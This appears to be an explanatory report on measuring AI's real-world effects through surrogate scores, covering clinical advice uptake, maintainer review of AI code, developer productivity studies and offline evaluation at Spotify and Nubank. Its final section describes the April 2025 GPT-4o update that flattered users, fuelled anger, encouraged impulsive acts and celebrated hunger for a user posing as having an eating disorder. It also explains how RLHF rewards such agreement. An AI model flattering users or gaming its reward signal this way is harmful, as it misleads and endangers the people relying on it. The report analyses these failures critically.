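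Clinical training doesn't ensure that people follow good advice from a model. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

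How an organisation introduces a tool can matter as much as the quality of the tool's advice. In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left serious warnings unresolved. The reduction rose to 13%, although the model was still GPT-4o.

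Evaluators can test for this without waiting to see who recovers. They could randomly assign people to one of two models and score the decisions those people make. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 54% would take about 390 people per model, far fewer than a trial of recovery needs. The scores would still be a surrogate for recovery, but unlike ratings of the answers alone, they would depend on what people told the model and what they did with its reply.

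## AI-written code, from passing tests to software people use

Researchers can measure whether AI-written code passes automated tests, whether project maintainers accept it, whether it stays in the codebase, whether it is released, and whether anyone uses the product. Each step can serve as a surrogate for the later ones, so software is one of the few fields where evaluators can see how much of an AI gain remains at each step.

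### Code that passes its tests but isn't accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a code change to fix each problem, and automated tests check the result. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR asked whether they would merge (accept) each change, without telling them who or what had written it. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

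The acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

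The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% also comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points, which is still large.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Users might never notice bad style, but it makes the code harder for the next programmer to change.

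METR cautions that the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. Human developers usually get comments on a change and revise it, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of corrections. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the AI changes easier to accept.

METR also used both measures to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

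| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but joint last by the maintainers' decisions, so someone choosing between these models by test score alone could easily have picked the wrong one. The horizon estimates are rough, and small differences in the last column mean little, but METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet its acceptance rate was barely higher, because many of the extra solutions that passed were badly written.

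Here, expert judgement corrected test results, which were a worse surrogate. A maintainer's decision also differs from a blind rating of a bank report because, in normal work, it determines whether users get the code. But METR didn't check whether the rejected changes would have caused problems, so the study can't show how often the maintainers were right.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

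Experienced programmers were much less reliable when they estimated how much time AI saved them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

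Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% CI 2% to 39%).

Developers do each task only once, so they couldn't compare the time it took with AI to the time it would have taken without it. They may have judged by effort instead. Watching a model write code is less tiring than writing it, even if checking and correcting the result takes longer.

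The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, and METR's later evidence suggests that newer ones save time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

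METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for 60 of them by 10% and for the other 40 by 60%, the average saving is 30%. If developers hold back half of those 40, the measured saving falls to 22.5%. METR also paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made them less willing to accept tasks without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

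People may be able to tell which tasks suit AI even if they misjudge how much time it saves. In a reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall.

Developers are reluctant to work without AI, so a study can compare two models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make the same program run faster. After about 4.4 hours of active work, people with Fable 5 had matched what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, but its endpoint was the program's measured running time, so the result didn't depend on anyone's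 opinion of the code or of their own speed.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

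### Twice as many changes at one company

Even an accurate measure of speed wouldn't show whether the faster work is good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Submitted changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

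AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use, though developers chose when and how much to use it. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong, so the share should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

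A stable share of failed changes is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because the number of failures affecting users can still grow. He and colleagues estimated that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, but the data can't show whether these repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Someone also has to notice a fault before developers can revert the change, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

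Human review became less thorough over the same period. The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The acceptance rate therefore became a less informative surrogate. A company that accepts about 90% of changes after careful reading knows more about its code than one that accepts the same share with hardly any comments. The maintainers in METR's study had better conditions, since they were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their judgements may be a poor guide to what a reviewer with twice the usual workload would catch.

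### From lines of code to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effects at more stages. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code under supervision; and autonomous agents, which complete assigned tasks alone. A commit is a saved set of edits, a pull request is a proposed change ready for review, and a release is a published version of the software.

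| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by about 180% but releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, whose effect on releases they could not isolate. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

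Developers may also start using a new tool because they are about to begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that were entirely due to busy projects, it would explain only a small part of the rise with interactive agents.

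The number of commits was a poor guide to releases when comparing tools. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and 94% among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex for interactive use. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters. A proportional rise for Codex adopters would have been about 14%, but their releases rose by 0.2% (95% confidence interval about −8% to 9%). Different kinds of people may have chosen the two tools, so this doesn't show that Claude Code is better at getting software released.

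Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of new Chrome extensions also increased, and new releases on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

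The researchers concluded that the extra apps mostly failed to reach users, but they went too far in ruling out the possibility that the apps served people with unusual needs. If the monthly number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rose by a third. Some of those apps could be very useful to small groups, even if total use stayed the same.

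### Why the gains shrink

It is tempting to conclude that AI writes a lot of bad code that nobody wants. But the gains could shrink in much the same way even if every line were excellent, because people still have to review, combine and publish the code. Demirer and colleagues represent this with a formula for how a gain passes from one stage to the next when the human work at the next stage stays fixed. With the values that best fit their autocomplete data, it becomes

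1/G³ = 0.75/A³ + 0.25

where A is the factor by which output grows at one stage and G is the factor at the next. If AI doubles output at one stage (A = 2), output at the next grows by 43%. One stage further on, the gain is 25%, and after that 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

Given autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code, the formula predicts a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% observed. The researchers chose the formula's values to fit those results, so the match isn't an independent test. But the formula does show how a large gain in code could shrink to a small gain in releases without any fall in quality.

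Evidence from companies supports the idea that review is a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that adopting AI agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed work items didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so poorer code may have been part of the problem. GDPval's estimate of time saved included time spent reviewing but not time spent waiting for a reviewer.

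Some of the shrinkage may come from the units used to measure output. Counting lines of code can overstate progress because AI tends to write wordier code, which adds lines without making the software do more. Counting releases can understate progress, since a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year even if each version contains twice as many improvements.

People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. METR (2026) analyzed seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated that they finished those tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but cautioned that their overall productivity had risen much less. Without AI, they would never have spent much of the saved time on those tasks.

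Downloads depend on users as well as developers. People have limited time for apps, so twice as many good apps won't necessarily get twice as much use. A new app may also take more than three months to find an audience. The app-store data also leave out software that companies build for themselves and improvements to existing apps. A fix that stops a banking app from crashing could help millions of people without adding a new app or download.

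The right response depends on the explanation. If review is the bottleneck, a company should free up reviewers or find safe ways to automate their work. If developers are using AI on unimportant tasks, faster review would only help them finish more of those tasks. An evaluator who measures only the first and last stages can see that the gain has shrunk but can't tell where or why it shrank.

### Which expert judgements held up

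The maintainers' decisions about specific changes were the most reliable judgments. The maintainers found faults that the tests had missed, including code that didn't solve the problem, which showed that the models' test scores overstated how much of their work was ready to use. They could see the code, knew the project's standards and had to decide whether to accept it. But their decisions were still noisy. They rejected about a third of the human changes that had previously been accepted, and nobody has checked their decisions against later bugs or users' experience.

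In the one trial that compared developers' estimates of their own speed with measured times for the same work, the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. They were expert programmers, but they had to judge how long the work would have taken under conditions they never experienced. To find out whether a new model speeds people up, evaluators should time them on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without it, and reserve expert judgement for whether the resulting code is good enough to accept.

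## Deciding whether to release a product change from offline scores alone

Companies with large online products can measure outcomes better than most users of AI can. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users a new version and others the old one, then compare what the two groups do. But a test can take weeks, and most tested changes are not worth releasing. At Spotify, about 12% of A/B tests end in the release of an improvement, according to the company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*.

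A team can get an offline score in hours by running both versions of the product on a set of test cases, having a judge grade the results and comparing the averages. The judge is often a language model but could equally be a panel of experts. In October 2026, Schultzberg, a statistician at Spotify, worked out when such a score is good enough for a team to release a change without an A/B test.

### One change, one data point

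Schultzberg tests for trial-level surrogacy by treating each past product change, such as a new prompt or model, like a clinical trial. Each change has a measured effect on the offline score and a measured effect on users in an A/B test.

Teams usually check a judge on single replies, for example by measuring whether it agrees with people. This kind of evidence can't settle whether to release a change. Scores can track task success across individual replies (individual-level surrogacy) even when a change's effect on scores doesn't predict its effect on task success (trial-level surrogacy), and the reverse can also happen.

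Suppose an AI agent answers customer support requests, and the offline score measures how thorough its replies are. One change makes replies about refunds more thorough, which helps customers solve their problems. Another makes replies about lost passwords more thorough, so customers give up halfway through the instructions. In both experiments, thoroughness accounts for the whole effect on customers, so the score meets Prentice's criterion. But the team still can't tell from a gain in thoroughness whether the next change will help or harm customers.

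A score can also fail Prentice's criterion and still predict whether a change will help customers. Suppose a reply's score depends on the quality of the product version that produced it plus luck in the grading, and the customer's result depends on the same quality plus unrelated luck, such as whether the customer was in a hurry. Among replies from one version, the score doesn't predict which customers will succeed. Knowing which version produced a reply helps to predict the result even when the score is known, so the score fails Prentice's criterion. Over thousands of replies, however, the luck averages out, and a change that raises the average score also raises the average result.

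Offline tests can rarely be used to check individual-level surrogacy. The judge grades replies to test cases, and no customer receives those replies, so there is no individual outcome to compare with each score.

### Removing the noise

A team can only estimate how its past changes affected the score and the users, and errors in those estimates make the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is.

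If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance on average, but they add to both variances. Let V be the variance of the true effects across changes and N the variance of the measurement errors, with S for the score and Y for the outcome. Then

observed R² = covariance² / [(V_S + N_S) × (V_Y + N_Y)]

= true R² × V_S/(V_S + N_S) × V_Y/(V_Y + N_Y)

The last two ratios are the reliabilities of the measurements. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points and the typical error is 1 point, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, both figures are 0.3 points, so the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the team could easily dismiss a useful score.

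The team corrects this by subtracting the error variances, which it can estimate from the data in each test, from the observed variances. Here the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and the squared covariance is 0.216. R² is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24 without the correction and 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6 with it.

The corrected R² is about right on average but can be well off in any one case. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones averaged 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

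The correction can also make a score look better than it is. If the judge grades the same conversations that the A/B test measures, the two errors will tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.98. The estimate can also be too high if the team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already scored well. The remaining variation can then be smaller than the noise being subtracted, and in one of Schultzberg's examples a true R² of 0.6 appears as 1.

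Very noisy outcomes are a further problem. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026), of the online retailer Zalando, studied an archive of 262 experiments in which the reliability of the long-term outcome was only 0.104. At that level, even a perfect surrogate measured without error would show an R² of about 0.1, and correcting for that noise would magnify random error about tenfold. Provenzano wanted to rank 69 short-term metrics by how well they tracked the outcome. The metrics and the outcome came from the same customers, so their errors were related. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for the method that removed the shared error most aggressively. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the short-term metric, did best at 85%. A team choosing between several offline scores may therefore do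 better with a lighter correction than it would need to estimate how well a single score predicts the outcome.

### When to release, test or reject

Once a team knows the relationship, it can predict what a new change will do to users. In the customer-support example, the score is the share of replies that a judge considers correct under company policy, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really solved. Past changes raised the score by an average of 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. For a new change with a measured score gain of x points,

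predicted effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance (0.465) divided by the observed variance of the score effects (5). True effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.216 points.

Suppose the team accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases makes things worse or has no benefit. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 × 0.216, or about 0.277 points. Solving for x gives a score gain of 2.94 points, the surrogate threshold effect for this product. The same calculation in the other direction gives the score change below which a product change has at most a 10% chance of helping.

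| Measured effect on the offline score | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| +2.94 points or more | Release | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and +2.94 points | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Reject | 6% |

The score settles only about a fifth of decisions. The risk is 10% for a change exactly at the threshold and lower for bigger gains, so about 5% of all released changes would fail to help. With a better surrogate, the team could skip more tests:

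| True R² | Score gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Released changes that don't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few surrogates in medicine reach, more than half of the changes would still need an A/B test. Using more test cases also helps, because it reduces the error in the score. If the team halves that error, the threshold in the main example falls from 2.94 points to 2.36.

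These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship. In practice, the team has to estimate it from past changes, and some sets of past changes are misleading. When Schultzberg simulated teams with 200 past changes and a 5% risk limit, an average of 3% of released changes failed to help, but 13% of the teams had a rule that exceeded the limit.

Mixing different kinds of change in one analysis can make a score look more useful than it is. If a team's prompt changes tend to lower both the score and the outcome by about 3 points, and its model changes tend to raise both by about 3, the R² for all the changes together could be 0.81 even if the score is useless for choosing among prompts or among models. Teams should therefore decide which changes to group together before they look at the results.

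Teams may not be able to tell when the score is a poor guide. In another simulation, it was a poor guide for a hidden group that made up a fifth of the changes. The estimated R² was almost exactly right (0.34, against a true value of 0.33), but 26% of released changes failed to help, despite a 10% limit. The estimate was correct for the average relationship, but that relationship didn't apply to the changes with the highest scores.

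The rule also covers only one outcome and doesn't account for the size of any harm. An A/B test would show whether a change makes the app crash or drives people away, even if the team wasn't trying to affect either. Spotify reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because of such side effects, none of which had shown up in an offline score. Spotify sells software for running experiments, so it has an interest in making this point. But if the figure is roughly right, a team that releases changes based on one score needs another way to catch side effects.

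### When the judge treats the two versions differently

So far we have treated errors in the score as random. A judge can also be biased, and this matters most if the bias differs between the old and new versions.

Suppose the judge marks 90% of correct replies as correct (sensitivity) and 95% of incorrect replies as incorrect (specificity). If these rates are the same for both versions, every effect on the score shrinks by 15%, because 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. This shrinkage is harmless because the trial-level R² stays the same and the team can rescale the effects.

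Now suppose the new version writes in an unfamiliar style, and the judge recognises only 87% of its correct replies. The new version really is better, with 65% of its replies correct, compared with 63% for the old one. The judge also passes 5% of incorrect replies from either version, so the share of replies it passes is

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

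A real gain of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. When only the sensitivity differs, the general formula is

apparent effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × real effect + change in sensitivity × share of the new version's replies that are correct

which here is 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25. A larger set of test cases wouldn't help, because nothing in the formula depends on the number of cases. With a million replies, the team would simply be more certain of the wrong answer.

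The bias can also favour the new version. If the judge were 3 points more sensitive to the new version's replies, the same gain would appear to be 3.65 points, enough for release without a test. Language models are known to favour their own output, so this could happen when a team switches its product to the model that also acts as judge. Human experts who recognise an AI's style could show the same bias.

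If the judge's accuracy might differ between versions, the team can estimate it for each by having people label a sample of replies from both. Detecting a small difference takes many labels. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87% would take about 2,800 labelled replies per version. If a team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by no more than 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points is consistent with anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

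Even an unbiased score can mislead if users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people adapt their requests to a new model, whereas an offline test gives both models the same requests. Suppose a new writing assistant succeeds at 95% of routine tasks, up from 90%, and 60% of difficult ones, up from 50%. If difficult tasks rise from 20% of requests to 60% because users trust it more, its overall success rate falls from 82% to 74%. An A/B test would show more failures even though the new assistant is better at both kinds of task, as the offline test would correctly show. The offline result may be the better guide to whether users benefit, since they now get help with harder work.

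### Failures that the remaining tests don't show

Once the team in the customer-support example starts using the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with score effects between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It collects no outcome data on the changes it releases directly, which are the ones that could do the most harm if the rule stopped working.

An offline score could well stop predicting real-world success once people know that it decides what gets released, because they will try to raise it. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* gives the example of a music app that uses the number of songs people like as a sign that they will keep using the app. A better recommendation system would raise that number, but so would a bigger "like" button. In one case from real experiments, a team's changes raised a short-term metric by 20%, but the long-term outcome barely moved.

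Schultzberg simulated a similar failure in the support agent. A team considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, each point of score gain beyond 2 lowers the expected effect on customers. The team keeps releasing about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them now fail to help, three times the agreed risk. A statistical alarm based on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, because the changes in those tests are mostly unaffected.

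The solution is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. Because the sample is random, these audit experiments estimate the average effect of all the released changes. In the original example, the released changes should improve the outcome by an average of 0.38 points, so a much lower average would be a warning.

With audits of 40% of releases, the alarm detected the failure in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 periods. The number of released changes that failed to help after the break fell from 59 per simulation to 23. The rule avoids about 29 A/B tests in each period, but the audits bring back about eight of them.

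An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because most users can have the new version while a small group keeps the old one. Spotify does something similar, according to Schultzberg. After many of its A/B tests, it gives 90% of users the new version and keeps 10% on the old one for several weeks to see whether the early gains last. A team could also audit some of its rejected changes in the same way to learn which good ideas it is throwing away.

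### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from headline tests run by the US media site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how often they clicked. Schultzberg removed tests affected by a randomisation fault and headlines that too few people had seen, which left 183 headline changes, each from a different test.

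The judge, a small 2024 model called GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get. Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could lower the observed R² by only about a third. After correction for this noise, R² was still only 0.023. A rough 95% confidence interval for the underlying correlation implies a true R² of at most about 0.1.

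The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it released nothing and sent every change to an A/B test. This was the right response to an uninformative score, but the result is weak evidence about offline scores in general. The judge rated clarity, while the outcome was clicks, and hiding an article's point can increase clicks. The 183 changes also fell into ten types, such as adding or removing a particular feature of the text. Each type had only 9 to 27 changes, so the analysis could have missed a useful relationship within one type.

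The same model did better at predicting clicks. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) had GPT-4o-mini predict headline click rates in 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question headline with a non-question headline. Questions lowered the real click rate by an average of 0.116 percentage points. The model also predicted a fall, but of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real one.

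Persson and colleagues then used real click data to adjust the predictions. With flexible machine-learning methods, the adjusted estimates were 0.072 and 0.079 points, about two-thirds of the real effect. The researchers report that these methods closed the gap, which is generous, although chance could explain the remaining difference. The result is an average over many headline tests, so it doesn't show whether the model could pick the better headline in each.

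Headline changes should be easy for language models to judge. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls the Upworthy headline data near-ideal because the changes are short pieces of text and the models were trained on a lot of writing about what makes headlines engaging. A new layout or pricing plan would be harder to judge, and past headline tests couldn't show whether a model's predictions about it were right.

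Human experts may struggle with the same task. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports that 15 experts agreed with each other fairly well about which pages had won real web-page tests, but picked the actual winners no better than chance. The paper comes from a company that sells AI reviews of web pages, and many of the recorded wins in its main dataset weren't statistically significant.

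### Customer support at Nubank

Offline scores seem to have worked much better at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. An LLM judge checked its conversations for specific failures, such as not looking up the delivery data or not collecting a full address. Three analysts who knew the work had labelled examples, and the judge matched their majority label 73 to 89% of the time on the four checks with published results.

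Nubank tested ten versions of the agent on real customers and compared each with the original. It measured customer satisfaction by asking how likely people were to recommend the service. Satisfaction rose most for the versions with the fewest failures. Two versions that cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points raised satisfaction the most, by about 37 points. A version that barely reduced failures had almost no effect on satisfaction.

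Gupta and colleagues' data are too weak to establish their conclusion that offline improvements reliably predict live ones. They give no figure for the correlation in the text. Even if it were 0.9, the 95% confidence interval with ten independent versions would run from about 0.62 to 0.98. The versions weren't independent, because later ones built on earlier ones. The original agent could only search help articles or pass the customer to a person, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement. Such large improvements would probably raise satisfaction and almost any sensible score. A team deciding whether to replace the ninth version with the tenth needs to know whether much smaller differences in the score predict live improvements.

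Nubank had also used the scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers. This was sensible, but it means the published data can't show whether the judge wrongly rejected a version that customers would have liked.

The relationship between failures and satisfaction also differed greatly between Nubank's agents. For one that helps customers with overdue debt, failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own checks, so a one-point drop in failures isn't equivalent across agents. If the drop required for release were based on the debt agent, it would be far too small for the credit-limit agent.

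Satisfaction is also an imperfect endpoint. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise it by passing difficult customers to human staff, so that the AI handles only the easy cases. This probably doesn't explain the card-delivery result, because the share of customers who solved their problem without human help also rose, by 29 points.

Nubank's results most likely differ from Upworthy's because Nubank's judge looked for faults that directly affect customers. Someone waiting for a card is worse off if the agent never checks where it is, whereas an Upworthy reader may be happy to click on an unclear headline. Nubank's changes were also much larger than Upworthy's. Even so, Nubank didn't release versions on their scores alone. It gave each new version to 1% of customers first, then expanded it while comparing its results with the old system's.

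## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test with real users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off. Four days after the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them even when they were wrong.

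### What OpenAI changed and what it missed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report results from removing the changes one at a time, so the thumbs ratings may account for only part of the problem.

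The offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The A/B test was a weak check because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them even if its advice has not improved.

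The expert testers were experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these vague concerns justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

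The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. Someone who asks for such a reply might well give it a thumbs-up.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.

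The experts' unease was a better guide here than users' short-term approval. But this is one case, and OpenAI didn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The testers also had long, open-ended conversations with the model, which could reveal a pattern that doesn't show up when comparing two replies.

### How training turns a slight bias into a habit

People can't rate every response a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strengthens any feature that raises the score, even one unrelated to task success.

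Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much. Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, where all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get another, their result reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^β

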